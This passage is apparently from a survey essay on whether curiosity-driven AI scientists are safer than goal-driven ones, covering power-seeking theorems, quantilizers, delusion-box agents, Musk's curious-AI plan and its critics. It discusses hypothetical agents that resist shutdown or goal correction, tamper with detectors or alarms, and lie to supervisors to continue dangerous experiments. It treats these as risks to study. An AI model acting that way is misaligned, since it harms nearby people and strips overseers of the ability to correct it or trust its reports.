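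Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward might change the world beyond recognition. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives useful results without catastrophe, much as testing 10 compounds gave better results than testing 1,000.

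The three researchers later proposed a scale for such harms in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). The top of the scale is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the bottom is the value of a world whose state has nothing to do with human preferences. A robot that knocked over a vase would be just below the top, while one that undid most of what people had built would be near the bottom.

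This work supports undirected exploration less than it first appears to. A working novelty search is not random, and a capable novelty-seeking agent would not lie on the floor. Marklund and colleagues allow an "outcome" to be a whole history of observations, so a novelty score is also a fixed reward for outcomes, and it contains almost no information about what people want. Their warning therefore applies to capable agents that seek novelty as well as those that pursue goals. Novelty scores can also reward measurement errors, because a freak reading is very different from all the earlier ones.

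### Subgoals that help with almost any goal

The other argument applies even when the score is not flawed. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that a wide range of goal-seeking systems would develop the same tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists these as improving oneself, preserving one's goals, protecting oneself, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The standard example is an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, which would calculate more of them if it controlled more of the world's computers.

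An agent told to find the strongest binder to a protein would have similar reasons to seek resources, avoid being switched off and resist changes to its goal. It could test more compounds if it had more hours on the robot, and none if someone switched it off. If the researchers changed the instruction to "find the strongest binder that isn't toxic", the agent would probably find a weaker binder, which is a worse result by its present goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) stresses that this reasoning doesn't assume the agent has feelings or a wish to live.

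Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. Their model has a finite set of states, each of which gives the agent some reward, and the agent moves between states by choosing actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

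$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over it. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, since the agent receives the same random reward forever. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two others has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

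To see why staying on is the best policy for most goals, suppose an agent can end up in one of four states: switched off, or in room A, B or C. It cares only about its long-run average reward, and the states give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being switched off gives the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, the best policy avoids shutdown. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the possible orders.

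Turner and colleagues prove a general form of this. For any reward function, they consider every version that rearranges its rewards among states. When one action leads to options that include a copy of the options after another action, at least as many versions favour the first action as favour the second. They also show that in many environments where shutdown is a single state with no way out, policies that maximize average reward tend to avoid it.

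The theorem describes optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Real agents see only part of their surroundings and are rarely optimal. The theorem also counts all the swapped reward functions equally, although designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and expect the main conclusions to generalize. They conjecture that an agent would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power takes it from others.

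### Objections to the argument from subgoals

Philosophers have objected that an agent will not necessarily do what would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe must therefore show that agents will want power so much that they will accept the disempowerment of humanity to get it. Thorstad argues that the theorem does not show this, because an agent that seeks "power" in the theorem's sense is only putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and a goal could be something like saving the whales.

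Thorstad's most effective objection is to counting states. Suppose a designer replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing except count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has more states than the rest of the environment, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will want, so counting states also gives little reason to expect them to avoid shutdown.

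The philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose basic desires are chosen at random, and his results are more mixed. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he finds some bias towards preserving those desires and towards "choices which afford more choices later on", but none towards survival. He concludes that people should give no better than even odds that the agent will make choices that promote its survival.

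These objections weaken claims about agents in general more than claims about a particular agent in a laboratory. We can see without counting reward functions that a program told to find the strongest binder does worse if it is switched off on the first day. We don't yet know how far it would go to prevent that. Thorstad thinks that current language models already understand the limits people take for granted. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused. The refusal is evidence that the model recognized the plan as wrong, but it is weaker evidence about an agent whose training has rewarded it for results over thousands of steps, because the model had nothing to lose by answering a hypothetical question.

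### How the arguments apply to AI scientists

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define an AI scientist as an agent that forms hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out research with little human supervision. They expect such agents to exploit flaws in whatever measure people use to reward them. An agent rewarded for successful predictions might try many analyses until one worked, or let its test data leak into its training data. An agent optimizing for efficiency might skip safety tests on cells and go straight to animal experiments. Tomašev and colleagues note that a market rewarding novel findings would have similar loopholes, so an undirected reward would not remove the problem.

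They apply instrumental convergence mainly to AI scientists that do AI research and so might improve themselves. They add that repeated self-improvement could gradually erode such an agent's ethical constraints. They recommend keeping these agents in isolated computer systems, with no web access and no way to acquire more computing power. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their proposal, in which AI scientists bid for laboratory time and trade credits for computing. An agent in that market could build up resources legally, and its owners might find it hard to tell useful investment from the dangerous behaviour the theory predicts.

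In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) is more cautious and treats the risks from highly autonomous, self-improving systems as speculative. His classification of scientific AI helps show where each argument stops applying. It starts with specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also includes assistants, which answer requests, and agents, which break a large objective into smaller tasks. Some agents also control laboratory robots.

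A program that ranks molecules is at the specialized end of the range of optimizers. It optimizes a proxy score, so it is fully exposed to any flaws in that score. It may rank a poison first by mistake, or because someone has reversed its toxicity score, as researchers once did in a demonstration. But it doesn't make plans, so it can't form subgoals. If people notice that the list is full of compounds that stick to many proteins, they can correct the score and run the program again.

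An agent that plans and runs experiments faces both problems, and each makes the other worse. A flaw in its score determines what it tries to achieve, and its subgoals give it a reason to stop people from correcting the flaw. It may also be able to tamper with the detector to produce high readings directly, a possibility that the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied with an imaginary "delusion box". The danger therefore grows as designers let the agent plan and control more, even if the target stays the same.

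### Milder optimization

If the danger comes from optimizing a flawed score too strongly, people could optimize it less strongly. Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer needs a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the compounds that experienced chemists would suggest. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of that distribution instead of taking the action with the highest score. This is useful because, as *Embedded Agency* explains, people may be confident that large errors in the score are rare across a distribution without knowing which actions have them.

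Because the quantilizer picks at random within the top fraction, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution $P$. If $c$ is any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm under the quantilizer $Q$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[c].$$

The bound holds even if nobody knows what $c$ is. In the example with sticky compounds, 1 in 100 was poisonous. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth can raise this risk to at most 10 per cent. The actual risk is about 9 per cent. The average true value is about 0.8, compared with −2.6 for taking the best of 1,000.

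However, the guarantee weakens quickly as selection becomes stronger. If the quantilizer picks from the top hundredth, the bound on the risk is 100 per cent, so it gives no protection. About 58 per cent of its picks are then poisonous, and the average true value is −1.2. The bound also applies to one choice at a time, so an agent that makes thousands of choices can accumulate a large risk. Limiting harm also does not ensure a useful result. Under Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy-tailed errors, an agent that picks at random from everything above a high threshold does little better than chance.

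The main objection to using quantilizers in science is that a trusted distribution contains few discoveries. If chemists would suggest a breakthrough only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer would need a $q$ of about one in a billion to be likely to find it, and the bound would then allow a billionfold increase in harm. Quantilizers suit work where people already know roughly what a good answer looks like.

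### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative to agents, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Since several theories may fit the same data, the system would weigh them by probability and report its uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues hope it could help human scientists and act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm.

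Such a system would have no goal for which survival or resources could be useful. It would also correct some of the errors caused by optimizing a proxy. Given the size of the test's errors in the first example, it would report that a compound with a reading of 4.6 probably had a true value of about 2.3. It would correct the readings of the sticky compounds only if one of its theories allowed for such compounds.

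A Scientist AI's lack of goals may be easy to undo. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action was most likely to produce a cure and have a robot carry out each answer. The combined system would pursue an outcome, even though the AI alone did not. A harder objection is that difficult research may require a system that pursues outcomes. Barnett and Gillen (2024) made this argument in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, before Bengio and colleagues published their proposal. People who ask for a cancer cure can describe the outcome but not the steps, and nobody can predict the obstacles. Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI that reliably overcame those obstacles would behave as though it were choosing actions to reach the outcome. Their argument is about systems that replace human researchers or speed them up enormously, for example thirtyfold,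 so a Scientist AI that gave more modest help would not contradict it.

Their argument is less convincing for research without a set goal. They say people can describe the outcome of novel science in advance, but their examples of large scientific projects include developing quantum mechanics and building microbiology from the first sightings of microbes. Nobody starting either project could have described its outcome. With a cancer cure, people know what they want, but somebody has to keep working until it exists. If a Scientist AI only answers questions, either people, who are slower, or an agent with a goal must do that work.

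## The case that a drive to learn is safer than a drive to achieve

Some researchers accept that an AI scientist will have to act in the world, but think it should act only to learn. An agent that seeks a high score can get one by doing its work or by interfering with the score. An agent that seeks knowledge seems able to succeed only by doing its work, because it learns nothing from a faked reading. The best-known version of this argument is in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), which compares four idealized agents that could each tamper with their own senses.

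### Four agents and a delusion box

The four agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives the simpler ones a higher probability. It discards environments that contradict its observations and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it shows what an agent would do if it learned and planned perfectly.

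The delusion box sits between the agent and the world. At each step the agent outputs an action and a short program for the box. The box runs the program on the world's response, and the agent receives only the result. At the start the program passes everything through unchanged. In a laboratory, the box might be access to the software that turns a detector's signal into a reading.

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. If there is a box, the agent can program it to show a reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects from honest work in a world that has a box. Programming the box is worth at least $P$, since it yields 1 if the box exists and can't yield less than 0 if it doesn't. Honest work is worth at most $Pr + (1 - P)$, which assumes a perfect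 reward of 1 in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

$$P > Pr + (1 - P), \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, the threshold is $1/1.5$, or two-thirds. At a probability of 0.7, for example, programming the box is worth at least 0.7 and honest work at most $0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65$. An agent that expects 0.9 from honest work does not switch until it is about 91 per cent sure. Both agents would switch at these thresholds at the latest, because the calculation uses the most that honest work could be worth. If honest work were worth 0.5 in every world, the first agent would switch at 50 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

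The goal-seeking agent gets a single reward when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and the reward halves with each step it takes. Suppose the real route takes ten steps, but a box that could display the right observations would take only three. The box is worth trying if the chance that it exists is above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. Likewise, if an agent were told to produce a cure and checked its success by reading a screen, it would change what the screen displays.

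The prediction-seeking agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It has the same task as a scientist whose theories are judged by their predictions. It succeeds by programming the box to show something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros, and so never observes anything interesting again.

The knowledge-seeking agent does the opposite, since it learns most when its expectations fail. It tries to make its history of observations, $h$, as improbable as possible by the standards of its original beliefs, $\rho$. Its utility is

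$$u(h) = -\rho(h),$$

measured at a fixed distance in the future. An improbable history is one that has ruled out many of the worlds the agent first thought possible. Suppose it starts with eight equally likely theories of how a reaction works, and each real test eliminates half of those that remain. After three tests only one theory is left, $\rho(h)$ has fallen from 1 to 1/8, and the utility has risen from $-1$ to $-1/8$. If the agent had programmed the box to show zeros instead, all eight theories would have predicted zeros, and the utility would still be $-1$. The agent does better by leaving the box alone and running the tests.

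In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said the intuition behind this result is that an agent can fake rewards, but not knowledge, by manipulating its environment. His interviewer compared the reward-seeking agent to laboratory rats that stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains when scientists let them.

### When the agents can be destroyed

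Ring and Orseau next put each agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. This changes the reward-seeker most. With the box set to show 1 forever, it can lose reward only if its code is changed. Ring and Orseau work through a simple case in which the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. In that case, the reward-seeker's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to survive. The argument from instrumental convergence treats survival as a means to some other goal, but here survival is the only part of the reward-seeker's goal left to pursue.

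If people can switch off a reward-seeker, it has a strong reason to stop them, even while it uses its box. It can still watch for threats because it needs to falsify only the reward, not its other observations. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, however, must replace what they see with something false, so they can't watch for threats while they use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first find a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

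The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to protect its code, since a simpleton would learn very little. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous". But survival alone brings it no reward. It has to keep encountering things it can't predict, which requires dealing with the real world. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

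Ring and Orseau offer most of these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs. The result for the knowledge-seeker covers only an agent that already knows how its environment works and chooses its actions accordingly, and it shows only that this agent won't use the box consistently. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave in much the same way.

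*Model-based Utility Functions* also raises the practical difficulty that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialized, whereas people want AI for many kinds of work. This difficulty is smaller in science than elsewhere, but it remains. A company that needs a malaria drug can't use an agent that has no preference between developing the drug and studying the parasite forever.

### The attraction of noise

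In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) also studied the knowledge-seeking agent on its own. He described it as needing no teacher and aiming "simply" to explore its whole world in the best possible way. He proved that, if it looks ahead in certain ways, its choices eventually become as good as those of an agent that knew the world from the start, a guarantee that AIXI lacks.

This early version has a serious weakness, which is that it can't tell ignorance from noise. An observation can be hard to predict because the agent doesn't know which theory is right, or because the outcome is random whichever theory is right. The total unpredictability of an observation $e$, measured in bits, is the sum of the two:

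$$H(e) = \underbrace{I(\nu; e)}_{\text{expected information gain}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[H(e \mid \nu)\big]}_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $\nu$ stands for the theories the agent is considering. An agent that seeks improbable observations is rewarded for the whole sum, so it is an entropy-seeking agent. In a deterministic world, which the 2011 theory assumed, the second term is zero and seeking entropy is the same as seeking knowledge.

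In the enzyme test that is right nine times in ten, the expected information gain is 0.53 bits, and the other 0.47 bits of the result's unpredictability are noise. If the laboratory also had a screen that showed a new random eight-digit number every second, each number would carry about 26.6 bits, all of them noise. An entropy-seeking agent would watch the screen indefinitely instead of testing the enzyme.

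The knowledge-seeker has the same weakness with the delusion box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the agent's resistance depends on the box being unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability. If the agent could connect the box to a source of random numbers, it could make its own screen and have an endless supply of improbable observations. So in a world with real randomness, the agent that supposedly can't deceive itself would have much the same temptation as the other three.

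In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed the definition by rewarding only the first term. Their agent, KL-KSA, is rewarded for Bayesian surprise, so it gets no reward from watching the screen once it has learned that the numbers are random. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead to traps it can't escape. In toy experiments, it behaved as the theory predicts.

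The repair is a good one, but it doesn't make the agent care which facts it learns. Unlike the screen, a printed book of a million random digits stays the same, so the agent can learn what it contains by reading it. If every digit was equally likely beforehand, the book holds about 3.3 million bits of information. Learning whether a drug causes birth defects answers a yes-or-no question and gives at most one bit, so an agent that counted bits would read the book first.

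This agent also differs from anything engineers are likely to build soon. A common way to make a system curious is to give an ordinary reward-seeking agent a bonus for surprising results. If the bonus reaches the agent as a number, the agent can raise it by tampering, as it could with any other reward. It has a drive to collect the bonus, which is different from a drive to learn. Ring and Orseau's argument applies only to an agent that values the knowledge itself and calculates that value from its own beliefs.

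### Musk's proposal

When Elon Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he made the much stronger claim that an AI trying to understand the universe would be the safest kind. His reason, as Dezeen quotes it from Reuters, was that "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity". According to CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*, he wanted the AI to be maximally curious and truth-seeking, and he compared humanity favourably with all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

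Ring and Orseau argued that a knowledge-seeking agent would keep looking at the world. Musk went well beyond that theory when he added that the agent would like what it saw enough to protect it.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, and Quartz reports that the division is now called SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's web page *Understand the Universe* describes a mission to build AI tools that help researchers solve hard problems. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* quotes SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which lists understanding "the true nature of the universe" among the aims that AI serves. ChainCatcher adds that the filing presents Grok, the company's chatbot, as a truth-seeking model that should help humanity understand the universe. A tool that helps people learn is more modest than an AI with an overriding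 curiosity of its own, and its safety doesn't depend on the AI finding people interesting.

Musk still makes the larger claim. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI can't understand the universe without being curious and continuing to exist, and that a curious AI would want to see where humanity goes. He does not expect humans to stay in charge of machines vastly more intelligent than they are, so the AI's values would have to protect people. He called these outcomes probabilities and said trying was better than not trying.

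Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe too, yet they aren't expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected areas for them instead. Patel then asked why an AI would find people more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk answered that getting rid of humanity would free enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, which would add little variety because they would all be much alike. It would also destroy the information about how humanity might have developed.

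That answer is somewhat persuasive, because most measures of curiosity do give diminishing returns. A novelty score would be almost zero for the millionth identical robot, and it might be high for one more century of human history. But the argument gives an AI a reason to protect people as a source of information, and that reason applies equally to every other unusual thing. The malaria parasite is also much more interesting than a rock. A curious AI might therefore preserve the parasite along with its victims, and it could keep both in a collection.

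Musk also said he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness. The reminder would be unnecessary if curiosity alone led to that result. He seems to be proposing two aims, curiosity and a fondness for people, and most of the protection would come from the second.

*Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) cites a report by *The Information* that in August 2026 Musk told employees of Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX should therefore build it first. Landymore finds this senseless, because an uncontrollable AI is uncontrollable whoever builds it. One answer, suggested by Musk's conversation with Patel, is that the first builder might choose the values of the AI that escapes. The plan then depends on whether curiosity is a good value and whether anyone can instil it.

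### Scott Alexander's reply

Five days after xAI launched, the blogger Scott Alexander answered Musk in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He sympathized with the plan and said that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI as long as it wasn't the whole safety strategy. But he objected that a maximally curious AI would be bad for people, and that nobody could build one on purpose.

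For the first, he points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that the flies are usually harmed as a result. An AI that found people interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness, or it might let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might also decide that studying an intact society is inefficient, dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, and then run simulations instead.

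Even an AI that began by studying happy people might move on. Alexander recalls that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats swim before they drown. This follows from how curiosity rewards work, since a repeated result brings less reward each time. Musk could reply that human history never repeats exactly, so there would always be more to learn. But it would also have to stay more informative than anything else the AI could do with the planet, and Alexander imagines that after a thousand years of human flourishing, a race of intelligent lizards would start to look more interesting.

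His second objection is that many different drives would produce the same behaviour during training, when developers reward an AI for behaviour that looks curious and penalize behaviour that doesn't. An AI might explore the jungles of Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune because it seeks to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could reach that goal by emptying the solar system, leaving no atoms to locate. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it was trying to understand. A third might seek complexity and favour random noise over people, because noise is more complex.

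Formal work on knowledge-seeking agents answers part of this. KL-KSA would ignore the noise. It would also gain little from a solar system it had emptied, because it is rewarded for learning and an empty region leaves little to learn. But these answers work because Orseau and his colleagues specified the reward exactly, and even they had to correct their first attempt. Training gives developers much less control over what a system ends up valuing. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity are satisfied better by something people would find very dull than by people themselves. The book of random digits is an example, even under the corrected definition.

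A forum post, *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, describes another drive that would look like curiosity: seeking the truth in order to get something else. Most people who seek the truth do so for this reason, while a child who loves dinosaurs learns about them for pleasure. An AI that sought knowledge as a means to another aim would explore just as eagerly during training as one that enjoyed learning. How it treated people would depend on that other aim, which its developers might never have identified.

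Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. If Musk told such an AI to be maximally curious and it began to vivisect people, he could tell it to stop, which he couldn't do if he had made curiosity its basic drive. Developers can also test obedience in ordinary office work long before an AI becomes dangerous, whereas overwhelming curiosity has few commercial uses. Alexander grants that Musk doesn't want to be a dictator, but says that choosing an AI's single drive still dictates its goal, and that Musk couldn't later reverse the choice.

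Another of Musk's reasons for avoiding moral training was his fear of the "Waluigi effect", in which teaching an AI a value makes it easy for the AI to flip to the opposite. Alexander thinks there is little evidence for this effect. He argues that if it were real, it would also affect curiosity, producing an AI that preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

### Truth without people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, make a similar pair of objections in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first say that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI, and cite Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.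 Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", and he found that changing its instructions didn't solve the problem, which lay in the underlying model.

The episode shows that an instruction about telling the truth can produce very different behavior. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because the company had changed the instructions of a finished chatbot rather than training a system from the start to value learning. A developer who did that training might fail in other ways, or less badly.

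Yudkowsky and Soares's other objection assumes that the training works. They argue that an artificial superintelligence that cared about truth above everything else would still be lethal, because "happy, healthy, free humans" are not an efficient means of producing truths. Alexander worries mainly that the AI would use people as experimental subjects, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what else it could do with the resources that people use. For example, land that feeds several families could instead hold a telescope or a computer, and the AI would make the exchange if it expected to learn more truths that way, even if it found people interesting.

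Musk's point about variety partly answers the objection, since an AI could learn about people as well as compete with them for land. How much land people would keep depends on unmeasured quantities, such as how quickly the AI would run out of things to learn from them. The objection also assumes an AI strong enough to take the land. A less powerful system that still needed human technicians to run its instruments would learn more by cooperating. Either reply would protect people only as long as they remained informative or useful.

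### Accurate beliefs and harmless behaviour

Resistance to self-deception is useful in a laboratory. A true knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to keep the detector working, repeat doubtful measurements and find out which compounds give a false signal because they glow at the wrong wavelength. It would correct many of the errors that a goal-directed search exploits.

But the agent has no corresponding reason to keep anyone else's beliefs accurate. Musk told Patel that "reality is the best verifier", because a rocket with a design error will blow up no matter what its designer believes. Patel answered that an AI could respect the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it had done. A knowledge-seeking agent might have good reason to lie. If its supervisors would stop an informative experiment once they learned it was dangerous, the agent would learn more by not telling them.

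The agent's utility also has no term for harm. Suppose it can either measure the spectrum of a dye, with an expected gain of 0.4 bits, or release a toxic vapour near the staff to see how they react, with an expected gain of 0.9 bits. It releases the vapour. It has no ill will towards the staff, and would have measured the dye instead if the expected gain from doing so had been 1 bit.

Designers could subtract a penalty for harm. If the agent lost 0.6 bits each time an injury alarm sounded, the vapour would be worth only 0.3 bits and the agent would choose the dye. However, the alarm is now a proxy that people have set, and the lack of such proxies was a large part of the case for a drive to learn. The penalty also gives the agent its first good reason to use the delusion box. The agent could program the box to silence the alarm and leave its other observations untouched, then release the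 vapour without losing the 0.6 bits.

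## Whether curious agents also seek survival and resources

An agent with a fixed goal has reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with almost any aim. A drive to explore avoids this danger only if survival and resources don't also help with exploring. There is reason to think they do, since a switched-off agent discovers nothing. Ring and Orseau expected their knowledge-seeking agent to protect its code. Other researchers have built simulated agents rewarded only for variety or control, and many of these agents still avoid death, find food and collect tools.

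### Variety requires survival

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that animals and machines act so as to make their own futures as varied as possible. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. An agent that follows it earns nothing for food or points. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

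$$V_{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right].$$

The first entropy, $H(A \mid s_t)$, measures how varied the agent's choices are in its present state $s_t$. An agent that picks among eight moves with equal probability gets 3 bits, and one with only one possible move gets none. The second entropy measures how uncertain the next state $S'$ is once the agent has chosen its action $a_t$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts. The discount $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the agent looks, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

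In this model, death is a state where the agent's only option is to stay there, so its behavior has no variety from then on. A far-sighted agent therefore avoids death, and looks for food if it would otherwise starve. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say the agent prefers survival only because it must survive to keep moving, which makes survival an instrumental subgoal.

In the first experiment, a variety-seeking agent moved around four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. It could store up to 100 units of energy, lost one unit at every step and died when it ran out. A second agent, the survival-seeker, earned a reward for staying alive, and 45 per cent of its moves were made random so that it lived about as long as the variety-seeker. The variety-seeker stored energy and then visited all four rooms, reaching every location unless the food was very poor. When its energy was low, it stopped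 wandering and went straight to the food. The survival-seeker spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent, which moved at random, died before it had seen much of the rooms.

In a second experiment, the agent played a mouse that had to leave its home to eat while a cat chased it. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the unguarded food. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while a mouse rewarded for survival went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time. When close to starving, the variety-seeking mouse risked being caught. The researchers also simulated a cart with a pole that had to stay within 36 degrees of upright. A survival-seeking agent held the pole nearly still, while a variety-seeking agent swung it from side to side without letting it fall. A simulated four-legged robot rewarded only for the variety of its actions learned to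 walk, jump and spin.

These agents avoided death but still took risks, because they used any safety margin to do more things. In a laboratory, such an agent might keep its own equipment working while running the reactor close to its limits.

In a more encouraging experiment, the agent shared its world with a pet that moved at random, and it could use a lever to open or close the pet's fence. When the agent valued only the variety of its own actions, it left the fence open about half the time. When it gave equal weight to the variety of what happened next, it left the fence open almost all the time, even though this meant giving up most of its chances to use the lever. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. However, the agent gained from the pet's freedom only because the pet moved unpredictably, and it would have had no such reason to free an animal that stayed still.

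In all of these experiments except the one with the four-legged robot, the agent had an exact model of its environment. Unlike a novelty score, the reward doesn't fall when the agent repeats itself, so the agent can walk around the same four rooms forever without earning less.

### Three rooms and an exit

A small example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a world has three rooms, A, B and C, and an exit that ends the run. The agent starts in A. From any room, it can stay, move to either other room or take the exit.

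An agent that earns a point for every step it spends in B goes to B and never leaves. If it earned only one point for reaching B, it would have no preference about the exit afterwards. So even a fixed goal gives an agent a lasting reason to survive only if the agent can't finish it.

A novelty-seeking agent earns a point whenever it enters a place for the first time, and the exit counts as a place. If it looks only one step ahead, rooms B and C and the exit are equally attractive. It takes the exit first in a third of runs and second in another third, so it leaves before seeing every room in two runs out of three. An agent with the same reward but a longer horizon visits B and C first, because that earns three points in total, while leaving immediately earns one. If someone tried to push it out after its first move, it would have a reason to resist. After seeing both rooms, it leaves on its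 own, because the exit is the last new place. In a world with 1,000 rooms, it would put off leaving until it had seen them all.

An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle never runs out of variety. Let $w$ be the weight it gives to each room and 1 the weight it gives to the exit, which leads to no further variety. It chooses among the four options in proportion to their weights, and the general solution by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reduces to

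$$w = (3w + 1)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the agent looks only one step ahead, every option has a weight of 1, and it leaves on one move in four. With $\gamma = 0.5$, or about two steps, $w$ is about 3.3 and the agent leaves on 9 per cent of moves. With $\gamma = 0.9$, or about ten steps, $w$ is nearly 20,000 and the agent leaves on about one move in 59,000. Lengthening the horizon alone therefore increases the agent's typical survival from four moves to tens of thousands.

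### Control as a goal in itself

Empowerment is an older measure, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent could change what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew: most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Formally, empowerment is a channel capacity, the most information that someone could reliably send through a channel. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions $A$ to its later observations $S$. In a state $r$, the agent's empowerment is

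$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(S; A \mid r),$$

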